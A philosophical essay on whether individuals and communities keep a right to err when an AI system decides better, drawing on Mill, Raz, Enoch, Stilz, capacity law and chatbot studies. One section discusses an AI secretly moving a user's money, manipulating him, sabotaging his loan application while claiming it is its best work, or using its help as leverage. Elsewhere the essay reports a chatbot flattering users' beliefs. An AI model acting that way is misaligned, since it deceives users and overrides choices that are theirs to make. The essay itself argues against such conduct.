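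Mill's other argument, in the book's third chapter, is about individuality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) cites this chapter for the central place of autonomy in his liberalism. Mill says that anyone with a "tolerable amount of common sense and experience" does best to lay out his life in his own way because it is his own, even if it is not the best way in itself. He concedes that a person might be guided along a good path and kept from harm without ever choosing for himself, but asks what that person's comparative worth as a human being would be. In his view, someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who chooses it himself must observe, judge and hold to his decision. Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, try cases and fight battles, and thinks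 it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them.

Some of Mill's arguments in that chapter are weaker if an AI system would decide better. He says that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use, but a hospital could reply that the patient has plenty of other decisions to practise on. He also thinks that society learns from people's "experiments of living", but it would need fewer of them if an AI system could predict how they would turn out. His claim that a life shaped by one's own character is a better human life is not weakened in this way, because it does not depend on anyone's ignorance. However, that claim applies more naturally to a plan of life than to a single prescription.

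It also supports the first premise of the autonomy argument better than the third. Mill was a utilitarian who treated individuality as one element of well-being. An AI system that weighed all the elements correctly would count the patient's individuality and would often conclude that the hospital should let her choose, but it would conclude otherwise when the other elements outweighed her individuality. For a claim that holds even then, we need an account of when deciding for oneself takes priority.

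### Raz's two tests

Joseph Raz developed his theory of authority partly against the philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) explains that Wolff claimed authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Raz thinks that people can have a duty to follow someone else's judgment, but only if the authority serves them. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out his two conditions for this.

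The *normal justification thesis* requires that a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following an authority's directives than by following those reasons directly.

The *independence condition* requires that, on the matter in question, conforming better to reason is more important than deciding for oneself.

In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who does not care about inflatable toys easily satisfies the independence condition, since she loses nothing by leaving the rule to the board. If making that decision herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the condition might not be met. Raz adds that meeting both conditions is not always enough to make an authority legitimate.

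Suppose that various institutions adopt an AI system's outputs as binding, and that the system always decides better, which satisfies the normal justification thesis in every case. A drug dose normally meets the independence condition too. Someone who takes a blood thinner wants enough to prevent a clot but not so much that she bleeds, and it doesn't matter to her whether she calculates the amount herself. The condition fails for choosing a spouse. That choice matters partly because of who makes it, so a marriage bureau would have no authority to pair people off even if it had a perfect record.

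Choosing a pension fund is more like choosing the drug dose. Enoch says that all he wants is the right retirement plan, and that handing the choice to someone better at it can itself be an exercise of autonomy. But some parts of the decision, such as whether to invest in arms manufacturers or how much comfort to give up at forty for comfort at eighty, look more like questions about what sort of life to lead. Similarly, the system could have authority over the doses within a treatment the patient has accepted without having any authority over whether she accepts it.

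Enoch draws a related contrast between choosing and believing. A man can sensibly say that his mother would pick a better partner for him but that he will pick his own, whereas it makes no sense for him to say that a formula is a theorem and also that it probably isn't, because a better mathematician has told him so. Autonomy gives people no reason to keep a belief that contradicts a source they admit is more reliable. If the patient accepts that the system is more reliable about kidneys than she is, she ought to change her mind about the drug. She keeps her claim to decide on her treatment, since Enoch separates what a person should believe from whether others may intervene.

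Raz's conditions leave open who decides when deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. If the hospital decides, with the AI's help, the patient has the last word only where the hospital allows it. If each person decides, anyone can extend her claim to decide by insisting that she cares about milligrams. Enoch admits that he has no explicit, non-metaphorical way of telling the two kinds of decision apart. Placani sees a deeper difficulty. The value of deciding well and the value of deciding for oneself may be incommensurable, so that a person could not weigh one against the other. Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, so in such cases they would not be justified in treating it as binding.

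The best answer is probably a public rule that reserves whole classes of decisions, such as marriage and consent to treatment, for the individual, who would have some room to add others. Such a rule will sometimes protect a decision that hardly matters to the person making it, but that is less bad than letting the better decider set the limits of its own authority case by case.

Enoch's discussion suggests that a large enough gap in competence can outweigh the value of deciding for oneself. He allows that if he were terrible at choosing partners and his mother could guarantee him eternal romantic bliss, it might be rational to let her choose. Roughly, if *g* is the improvement from deferring and *a* is the value of deciding for oneself, the independence condition is satisfied whenever *g* is greater than *a*.

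But *g* has a limit, even as machines improve. A perfect matchmaker can only find the best partner available, so a man who already chooses fairly well has little to gain from it. We should also measure *g* from the decision a person would make after hearing the system's advice, and advice can close much of the gap. The nine physicians who read an AI system's recommendations followed the guidelines more closely afterwards, while still making the decisions themselves. The patient is a harder case because she has already rejected the advice, and for her *g* may be several years of life.

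Even if *g* exceeds *a*, it follows only that she ought to defer. Enoch's example is about what would be rational for him to do, and he does not suggest that his mother could marry him off without asking. Likewise, Raz's conditions help establish that the patient has a duty to follow a directive. The hospital would need a further argument to show that it may enforce that duty, and that argument would have to justify violating her sovereignty.

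Raz would narrow the right in another way. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes him as writing that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". This condition still protects some errors, because a choice can be good without being the best. A second-best treatment may still help, and an imperfect husband may be kind. But if the patient's own plan were a disaster, her authorship of it would have no value on Raz's view, and the hospital could perhaps restrict her to its ten best plans. Enoch examines these passages in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* and concludes that Raz's claim is too strong. The dessert example supports Enoch, because the son took something from his father even if there was nothing good about eating the dessert, although what he took may not have been worth much.

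### Unwise decisions in law

In many places, the law protects people's authority over their own treatment whether or not someone else would decide better. Under section 1(4) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise decision". People lack capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain means they cannot understand, cannot retain, or cannot use and weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. The test requires only a threshold level of competence, which the patient with heart failure has.

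The courts have applied the test even when a life was at stake. In 2015 a London hospital asked the Court of Protection for permission to give dialysis to a woman who had damaged her kidneys with an overdose. Treatment gave her a good chance of recovery, but she refused it because she felt her life had lost its sparkle. The judge found that she had the capacity to refuse, and she died.

Medical ethics often sets a similar standard. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* describes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's account, in which an autonomous decision requires sufficient but not full understanding.

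When a person falls below the threshold, the Act requires others to decide in her best interests and to consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. In Enoch's terms, the law protects the sovereignty of people who have capacity and gives some weight to the non-alienation of people who do not. An AI system with accurate information about a person's values might therefore have no authority while she has capacity, but a large and legitimate role once she loses it.

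Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further by recognising that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requiring states to provide the support they may need to use it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not deny anyone legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills. On that reading, even the English threshold is too demanding. *The Duty Against Paternalism* makes a similar philosophical argument that the freedom of children and of people without mental competence deserves protection even when their choices are defective. This is hard to accept without limits, since a toddler should be stopped from drinking bleach. But neither the English Act nor the convention makes the right to decide depend on whether someone else would decide better.

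These laws are weaker evidence for the autonomy argument than they seem, because legislators had other reasons for passing them, including a long history of doctors and institutions abusing their power over disabled people. When Parliament passed the 2005 Act, the alternative to letting patients make unwise decisions was letting other fallible people decide for them. A trustworthy machine would remove some of the reasons for a threshold, so the law's justification would have to depend more on sovereignty.

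The law also gives people less than full authorship. An English patient may refuse every treatment her doctors offer, but she cannot make them provide one they think is wrong for her. British employers must enrol most workers in a pension, and although workers may opt out of it, contributions to the state pension are compulsory. This difference roughly fits the independence condition, since people have less at stake in deciding about pensions for themselves than in deciding what happens to their bodies.

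### Errors that end a person's power to choose

Some mistakes destroy the ability to decide for oneself, which the right to err is meant to protect. Suppose a man of forty refuses a minor operation, and an AI system correctly predicts that without it he will have a stroke within a year and never again be able to make a decision. His doctors could operate against his wishes and leave him in charge of the rest of his life. If authorship is so valuable, it seems perverse to respect one bad choice when that would deprive him of forty years of choices.

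This objection treats authorship as something to be maximised, but the third premise describes a duty that others owe to the forty-year-old. Preventing several breaches of a duty does not usually justify committing one. A woman who must not read her brother's letters may not open one just because doing so would stop a nosy neighbour from opening ten. Her brother may ask her to open it, and the forty-year-old may likewise agree to the operation, because the choice belongs to the person who is owed the duty.

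People could also rarely use the right to decide for themselves if others could take over a decision whenever doing so would leave the person with more autonomy in future. Almost every important decision affects later ones, so others could keep taking over for the same reason, and the right would belong mainly to people with very little time left to live.

A critic can avoid that result by limiting the objection to mistakes that end a person's power to choose. The narrower objection has real force, because the duty to respect the man's decision is *pro tanto* and his own future autonomy is one of the things that could outweigh it. Enoch similarly says that nudges away from self-destructive choices may serve a person's autonomy on balance and may be justified, although they still fall short of the ideal.

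Much then depends on why the man refuses and what his doctors propose to do. If he does not believe the prediction, they could insist on a second conversation or ask him to wait a week before signing the refusal. That would take away very little of his authorship and might save all the rest. If he believes the prediction but refuses because of his faith, operating would violate both his sovereignty and his deepest commitments. Forcing the operation on him would be hard to justify in either case, and English law would not allow it as long as he has capacity.

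The objection is more persuasive when the person chooses to give up authorship itself. Mill thought that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because the reason for leaving him free to choose is his liberty, and the sale would end it. Someone who signs away every future decision chooses to become incapable of deciding, unlike the man who refuses the operation.

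## Handing decisions over and taking them back

People rarely sign away every future decision, but they often hand over single ones, increasingly to machines. Someone who lets an AI system pick her route, her mortgage or her dose is making a choice of her own, often a sensible one, and this does not seem to make her less self-determining. But a person can also choose to give up all her later choices. If consent to that counted in the same way as consent to a route home, the hospital could permanently end the heart patient's claim by getting her signature once.

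Suppose she has a brother with the same illness who thinks the AI system is wonderful. He might take its *advice*, in which case it recommends a change to his drugs and nothing happens until he agrees. He might *delegate with a power to override*, letting the system run an automatic dispenser and book his appointments while he can still overrule it or switch it off. Or he might delegate *irrevocably*, agreeing that it will manage his treatment for the rest of his life and that his later objections will not count.

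A patient who takes advice from an AI system still makes the decision himself. Delegation with a power to override is harder to classify, because he may never notice most of what the system does. A dose change he didn't know about is still his decision in a thin sense, because he chose who would decide and can end the arrangement at any time. That is enough for doses, since he has no interest in choosing them himself. It would not be enough for heart surgery. If the system booked the operation and the surgeons went ahead because he had not objected by a deadline, his final say would have been only nominal.

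The power to override protects his sovereignty only if he can really use it. He has to find out what the system is about to do in time to stop it, and he must be able to stop it without losing something essential, such as his place at the clinic. With ordinary systems, he also has to be able to tell when something has gone wrong. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that radiologists learn to spot a failing MRI scan, for example when a patient has not held their breath, whereas AI systems usually fail without any such sign. People then trust these systems too much or too little, and cannot tell which of their own decisions serve their aims.

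If we assume the AI decides better, spotting its failures matters less, and most of the brother's overrides will be mistakes. His power to override is then a small right to err. He might be better off never using it, but it keeps him in charge. People seem to want this control even when they have little use for it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people forecasting students' test scores were much more willing to rely on an imperfect statistical model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

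### Mill on selling oneself

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that a contract of slavery should not be enforced, because selling himself defeats the purpose of leaving a man free to choose. Freedom, he writes, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". The same reasoning applies directly to irrevocable delegation. Mill says we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone because a man's choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable, and because his good is on the whole best served by letting him pursue it in his own way.

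An AI system that decides better than we do could weaken the part of this argument about evidence. Mill can say that a man's choice at thirty tells us little about what he will find endurable at fifty, but a system that knew the brother well might correctly predict that he would be content with its decisions for the rest of his life. The part about purpose does not depend on how well anyone can predict this. If we honour his agreement because his life is his to run, we cannot use the same reason to justify ignoring him for the next thirty years.

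In his 1972 paper *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin read Mill's passage as justifying more than Mill wanted. On Dworkin's principle, we may overrule a person's choice to preserve a wider range of freedom for them. Doctors could then perhaps operate on the man of forty who refuses to prevent his own stroke. But Mill is discussing whether the law should *enforce* a slavery contract. If a court declines to enforce it, the would-be slave may still obey his master until he dies but remains free to leave, whereas the doctors would have to operate on a man against his will. One can therefore accept Mill's conclusion about slavery without accepting Dworkin's principle.

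Other critics think Mill is too restrictive. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. Joel Feinberg held in *Harm to Self* (1986) that a person's sovereignty over himself extends in principle even to this. He defended the law's refusal to enforce such contracts mainly by arguing that nobody can be confident so extreme a choice is voluntary. That argument would be weaker if an AI system could reliably tell whether a choice was voluntary.

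These critics have a point, because people often bind their future selves by making promises. But a promise is made to somebody, who relies on it and loses something if it is broken. Wilhelm von Humboldt thought that either spouse should be able to dissolve a marriage just by declaring the wish to, and Mill replied that a person who has encouraged others to build their lives on a promise acquires obligations to them. Nobody has built a life on the brother's obedience to the dispenser. If he changes his mind, the company that supplies the system may lose a fee, which he can pay. So, whatever one thinks about slavery, the case for holding him to a lifelong delegation is weaker than the case for enforcing most contracts.

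A better objection is that self-binding can serve a person's autonomy. In Britain, a gambler can register with GAMSTOP, which shuts him out of licensed gambling websites for a minimum period he chooses, of at least six months. He cannot cancel during that period, so he has made an irrevocable delegation, but it would be perverse to call this servitude. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes room for similar arrangements with AI. It distinguishes consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to align his immediate actions with his higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. On this account, a son who snatches away his father's dessert is imposing on him unless the father asked him to.

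This objection shows that irrevocability comes in degrees. The gambler gives up one activity and can ask to have the exclusion lifted after a minimum period, while the brother would permanently give up a large part of his life. English law draws a similar line when people appoint someone to decide for them under a lasting power of attorney. The person who grants the power can revoke it while she has the capacity to do so, and it continues after she loses capacity, which is when she needs it. The attorney must be a person or, for property and money, a trust corporation, so nobody can yet appoint an AI system, but the same rule would suit one well. The brother could let the system decide now, subject to his override, and arrange for it to continue if he develops dementia.

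A person who delegates on these terms exercises his self-determination. If he tries to delegate every decision permanently, he gives it up, and others should treat his agreement as an instruction that stands until he withdraws it.

### Many small delegations

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could lose their self-determination without ever formally giving it up. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests, so his argument doesn't depend on the AI deceiving or exploiting anyone.

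1. Once a system decides some matter better than a person does, it makes sense for her to hand that matter over.
2. As systems improve, this becomes true of more and more matters.
3. People lose abilities they do not use, including the ability to make decisions.
4. So a person who hands over each matter when it makes sense to do so will end up unable to decide for herself, although she never chose that outcome.

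Krook adds that institutions will come to prefer the machines' decisions and will resist anyone who wants to take back the power to decide. He compares the result to putting the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who cannot manage her affairs.

The argument has the same structure as a puzzle that the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has a thousand settings above zero. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth taking, but together they leave him in such agony that he would give back all the money to escape it. The brother could go wrong in the same way by letting the system handle his drugs, then his meals, then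 his money and finally his letters to his daughter, because handing over one more matter never seems to make a difference.

Self-directed people have always relied on experts. They follow their solicitors' advice about wills and their mechanics' advice about brakes, which leaves them more time for what they care about. Buijsman and colleagues concede that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if he produces better code with AI, because depending on help in one task often increases a person's overall autonomy. Similarly, a navigator who has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still get where she wants to go with a satellite receiver.

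This reply works well against Krook's third premise, in which Krook moves too quickly from losing particular skills to losing the ability to decide. Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence that skills do fade. Financial professionals who relied on decision-support systems reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work alone. Auditors who had mainly used audit software were worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. In another experiment, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool and much worse feedback once it was removed, although that study did not follow them over time. These losses are within particular jobs and do not suggest that a woman who stops working out her own doses will become unable to decide whether she wants treatment.

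But each expert handles only part of a person's life, while a general AI system could handle all of it, and this difference supports Krook. People who consult many experts keep exercising judgment, because they have to compare them, drop some and decide how much each one's subject matters. A single system that handled everything could also decide for people when to rely on it. And some of the skills people might lose are close to the ability to run their own lives. If the brother has had help every time he wrote to his daughter for five years, he may no longer know what he wants to say to her.

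So he can safely lose many skills as long as he can still judge what he cares about and review what he has handed over. Without that ability, he would have no practical way to take his decisions back. On the view that anyone with threshold competence has the right to decide, he would also lose that right by falling below the threshold. He therefore has good reason to settle in advance which decisions he will always make himself, just as Quinn's man should pick a stopping point before he starts.

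Krook supports his worry with a comparison to the "happy slaves" of American pro-slavery writers, and holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. That claim is too strong for decisions about doses and drains. Krook also quotes a more useful definition, on which a free person is not "subject to the arbitrary power of another". By that standard, the brother is free as long as his off switch works, however much he delegates. A man whose insurer controls the system and could change its aims at any time is not entirely free, even if all the system's decisions so far have been excellent.

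### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), the largest study of how people hand decisions to a chatbot in practice, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe signs of each problem. On a test set, over 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

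Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A user who regularly asks whether she is a good person shows moderate potential for distorted value judgments, and one who tells the chatbot that she trusts only its ethical guidance shows severe potential.

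| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048 percent |
| Value judgments | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018 percent |

The right-hand column comes from Sharma and colleagues, and the rounded rates come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of their work. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind was much more common when the subject was personal. It appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

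Some people had a chatbot write their romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked it whether to shower or eat first. Most of them sought this direction, and few pushed back. Some who sent the drafted messages regretted it and wrote that "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 other interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, to see how users felt about such exchanges. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, but above average when there were signs that they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Disempowerment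 potential became more common in the rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say whether the chatbot, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

This is good evidence that many people willingly hand over personal decisions and like doing so, at least at the time. It is weaker evidence for Krook's view. The study looked at conversations one at a time, so it could not show whether anyone's ability to decide declined, and it explicitly does not count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. It also did not test an AI that decides better than its users. The chatbot most often distorted people's beliefs by flattering the ones they already held, a fault that a better system would not have.

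The definition also doesn't measure whether someone has the right to err. The heart patient wrongly believes that a drug will ruin her kidneys, so she counts as partly disempowered, although nobody has taken the decision from her. Her brother would not count as disempowered under a system that had accurate information and perfectly expressed his values, even if he could never switch it off. Sharma and colleagues measure something close to Enoch's non-alienation, which a person can have without any say in the decision.

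### What people pay to keep a decision

In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people often pay to keep decisions they could profitably hand over. The best-known example is in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz. The experiment had to separate the value people place on deciding from the value they place on getting a better result, which is difficult because people usually want to decide in order to get what they want.

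The experiment paired participants as principals and agents. Whoever held the right to decide chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost that person more but made success more likely. The principal held the right at first, and stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to give it up. At that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive to her. Each option also amounts to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. Later in the experiment, the principals put a price on these lotteries with no decision attached.

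A principal who cared only about money would value the two lotteries equally, but most did not. On average, principals valued the lottery that came from handing over the decision 16.7 percent more than the one that came from keeping it, which means they had required a premium to let someone else decide.

Other experiments found similar results. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) let people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about their chances, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that people delegated too little, even after allowing for overconfidence, and seemed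 to know this was costing them money.

It is less clear what people were paying for. In *Decision Rights* (2017), Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate a wish to choose, a wish for power over others and a dislike of others interfering in one's results. The dislike of interference explained more than the other two. If that is right, people might pay less to keep a decision from a machine with no interests of its own, or more if they regard the machine as belonging to a company, but none of these experiments tested either possibility.

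They do lend some support to one premise of the autonomy argument, that making the final decision has value apart from its results. A philosopher who denies this now has to explain why people knowingly pay to make it. He could call this a bias, like a gambler's preference for throwing the dice himself, but he would have to argue for that.

Wanting to decide does not establish a right to decide. People would also pay for power over their neighbours, but that does not entitle them to it. In the experiment by Bartling and his colleagues, the principal's choices affected the agent's earnings too, so her wish to decide was partly a wish to decide for somebody else. Rights also do not vary with the strength of a person's preference. A patient who would not pay a penny to choose her own treatment has the same right to refuse an injection as one who would sell her house for that choice.

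The size of the premium is a further problem for basing the right to err on it. If the right were only as strong as people's preference for deciding, a hospital could override it whenever the AI's plan was, say, a fifth better than the patient's own. The experiments show that taking over a decision deprives people of something they value, which the hospital ought to weigh, but a duty not to take over requires the argument from sovereignty or something like it. The thumbs up in the study of chatbots are no better as an argument against the right, since a person who enjoys being told what to do still has the right to stop listening.

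### Warning, declining and overriding

What does the claim require when a person wants to make the decision himself and is about to choose badly? Suppose a man of sixty asks an AI system to help him put his savings into his friend's restaurant. The system correctly predicts that the restaurant will fail within two years. The money is his, and he has no dependants.

His claim rules out taking the decision from him. The system may not move the money somewhere safe, report a false suspicion to his bank, or deliberately lose the paperwork. His claim also rules out manipulation. An invented rival investor or a carefully timed reminder of his late wife's caution might save him, but only by bypassing his judgment. A plain warning is still allowed. The system can give him its forecast and its reasons, tell him how many similar restaurants have closed, and say things he would rather not hear. But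 it is no longer informing him if it brings up the forecast every morning until he gives in.

The AI may generally decline to help the man, because a right against interference is not a right to assistance. In Hohfeld's terms, he has a claim that others *not stop* him from investing in the restaurant, but he would need a further claim for anyone to have a duty to draft his business plan. Similarly, a friend who thinks the restaurant is a terrible idea may refuse to help him paint it without violating his rights.

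Refusing to help someone differs from taking the decision away from him only if he has another way to act. If the man has delegated control of his accounts to the system and it refuses to transfer the money, it has blocked him. Because the company that runs the system has taken over the means by which he acts, it owes him either the transfer or prompt control of his accounts. The same is true if every bank in the country uses the system and none will deal with him unless it approves.

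Refusals can also be dishonest. If the system writes a deliberately weak loan application and presents it as its best work, it interferes with his plan by deceiving him. It should tell him that it will not help, so that he can write the application himself. It also should not use its help as leverage, for example by offering to keep managing his diabetes only if he drops the restaurant.

None of this gives the system a duty to refuse. Helping an adult carry out a foolish plan for his own money is often decent, and habitually refusing would be paternalistic even where it violated no right. A company may also owe people help because it promised to help them, or because they depend on it as they depend on a doctor. All these duties fall on the people who build and run the system, and two of the largest developers have published rules on the subject.

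### Developers' rules on user autonomy

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recognises a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes and try to fix it that way. This goes beyond a right to err, since it asks the model to help carry out a choice it thinks is worse. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It concedes that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult.

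OpenAI's rules are similar in substance. Its *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy where that was safe and feasible, and ruled out using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. In October 2026 the company replaced it with a version built around five values, including human agency, and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and reports new default rules for supporting it. That aim goes further than non-interference and is relevant to Krook's worry about lost abilities. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and judges them alike in philosophy and practice.

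The new version is based on a different value, faithfulness to human intent. According to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, this means that models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, not just carry out instructions literally. This usually serves users well, but it could work against someone who errs. If the man with the restaurant has told the system for years that he wants a secure old age, it might treat his instruction to invest as a slip and his wish for security as his real intention, serving his commitments at the expense of his say. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should look behind a request to the user's final goals, which carries a similar risk, but it should also avoid assuming too much about what he "really" wants. The safest policy for both companies is to use what they know about a user to interpret an unclear instruction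 or question a surprising one, and to follow a clear instruction that he has confirmed, or openly decline it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both let businesses that build products on the models restrict what users may do with them, within limits each company sets, so users do not have the final say. A hospital could therefore deploy a model that discusses only treatments the hospital has approved, and a patient who objected would have to complain to the hospital. The rules also do not guarantee how models behave. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its rules. When OpenAI tested earlier models against its rules as a whole, it found compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

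## A community's right to govern itself badly

A town that votes for the worse budget resembles a patient who refuses the better treatment, but it is harder to say who would hold the right to err, because no single resident decides the budget the way the patient decides her treatment. Suppose 10,000 other people vote, and each is equally likely to choose either budget. The chance of a tie, which one more vote would break, is about 0.8 percent. If each voter is instead 52 percent likely to choose one particular budget, the chance drops below one in 300,000. The residents who wanted the winning budget therefore had hardly more control over the result than those who opposed it.

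Suppose a mother voted for the better budget and her children go to the town's schools. If her vote gave her only that tiny chance of deciding, she would be foolish not to trade it for better schools. So collective self-determination has to protect something that people have only together, and the town's right to err cannot simply be the patient's right added up over ten thousand people. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, describes collective self-determination as enough people actively shaping the world in accordance with their values. Someone can care about being part of this even if her own contribution is tiny. A member of a choir of two hundred knows that nobody would miss her voice, but she would still be unhappy if the audience heard a recording of a better choir instead.

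### Self-government and good government

Campaigners against colonial rule made the claim most plainly. The United States said it was occupying the Philippines to improve "the well-being, prosperity, and the happiness of the Philippine people", as Stilz reports in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015). Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippine Commonwealth in 1935, said he would rather have a country run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. He added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. This separate argument treats self-rule as a means to better government later, and it would lose its force if the foreign ruler were certain to stay good.

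In December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on the independence of colonial peoples, with 89 votes in favour and none against. It ruled out using a territory's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation as a pretext for delaying independence. On its face this is more generous than English law on patients, who keep the right to decide only while they have capacity. But colonial powers had claimed for decades that their subjects were not yet fit to govern themselves, and the states that voted for the declaration had good reason to distrust that excuse. The two UN human rights covenants of 1966 state the right without mentioning the excuse. Under them, all peoples may "freely determine their political status", with no requirement that they do so well.

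Stilz compares three explanations of why colonial powers had a duty to leave. On the *instrumentalist* view, they had to leave because they governed unjustly. This plainly fits King Leopold's Congo, where officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber, and up to half the inhabitants died. But it gives no reason to object to a colonial regime that protected everyone's basic rights, and Stilz thinks most people would still object to one. Citizens benefit from their institutions as "takers", but they also have an interest in being their "makers".

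On the *democratic* view, colonialism was wrong because it denied colonised people political representation. If France had given every Algerian an equal vote in a parliament with a large French majority, it would have met this objection, but many Algerians would still have wanted independence. Stilz prefers an *associative* view, on which people have an interest in sharing institutions that they can affirm as a joint project. She accepts that this interest could also support autonomy for indigenous peoples or more independence for Scotland or Quebec. When a group feels alienated from its institutions but has the vote and is treated justly, she thinks its claim is weaker and may justify imposing only moderate burdens on others.

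People governed by a superior AI system would also be takers of their institutions, however well it treated them. The comparison with colonial rule is otherwise loose. Colonial rule ranked one people below another, and it is hard to keep that history from affecting how we react to an imaginary colony with kind rulers. A machine that belonged to no other people would not insult its subjects in the same way, but they would still have an interest in making their own institutions. Anyone who thinks that interest is enough to condemn even a just colonial regime has a reason to object to the machine.

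### Being right without a right to rule

In her book *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), Stilz turns this interest into a theory of when a state may rule. In *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with Stilz, Morales-Gálvez lists her three conditions: the people must rightfully occupy their territory, the state must secure basic justice, and the people must be self-determining. A state can meet all three and still be unjust, because basic justice is only part of justice.

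Two of her examples show that justice and legitimacy are distinct. In the first, a band of vigilantes believes that John Rawls had the correct theory of justice and forces everyone else to live by it. Even if Rawls's theory is correct, the vigilantes have no right to enforce it. In the second, a legitimate state favours Catholicism. The state may be wrong about what justice requires, but it may still have a right to act on its view.

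1. Having the correct view of justice does not give anyone the right to enforce it.
2. A legitimate procedure of collective self-determination does give a state that right.
3. Such procedures sometimes produce mistaken views of justice, and the state does not lose its right each time one does.
4. So a legitimate state may enforce some mistaken views, and others may not stop it merely because they know better.

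The vigilantes resemble a national government that trusts a superior AI system and imposes the system's budget on the town. The argument does not depend on the possibility that the vigilantes are wrong, so a more accurate system would not weaken it. Stilz writes about states, and her reasoning applies to a town only to the extent that its residents are entitled to run some of their affairs as a community.

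Christopher Wellman has defended collective self-determination at length, but in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) he argues that it cannot protect injustice. He denies that individuals have a right to violate other people's rights, and he extends this denial to states.

Even if individuals must be left alone when they are merely stingy or rude, it does not follow that a state must be left alone when it commits injustices, because injustices violate people's rights.

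He then raises a dilemma about Stilz's examples, such as the state that favours Catholicism. If that state violates nobody's rights, for instance because it only puts up Christmas cribs and pays for a few feast days, it does nothing unjust and needs no right to do wrong. If it violates the rights of Protestants and atheists, say by keeping them out of public jobs, it is no longer obvious that others must leave it alone. The example therefore seems to support a right to commit injustice only while it is unclear which kind of state it describes.

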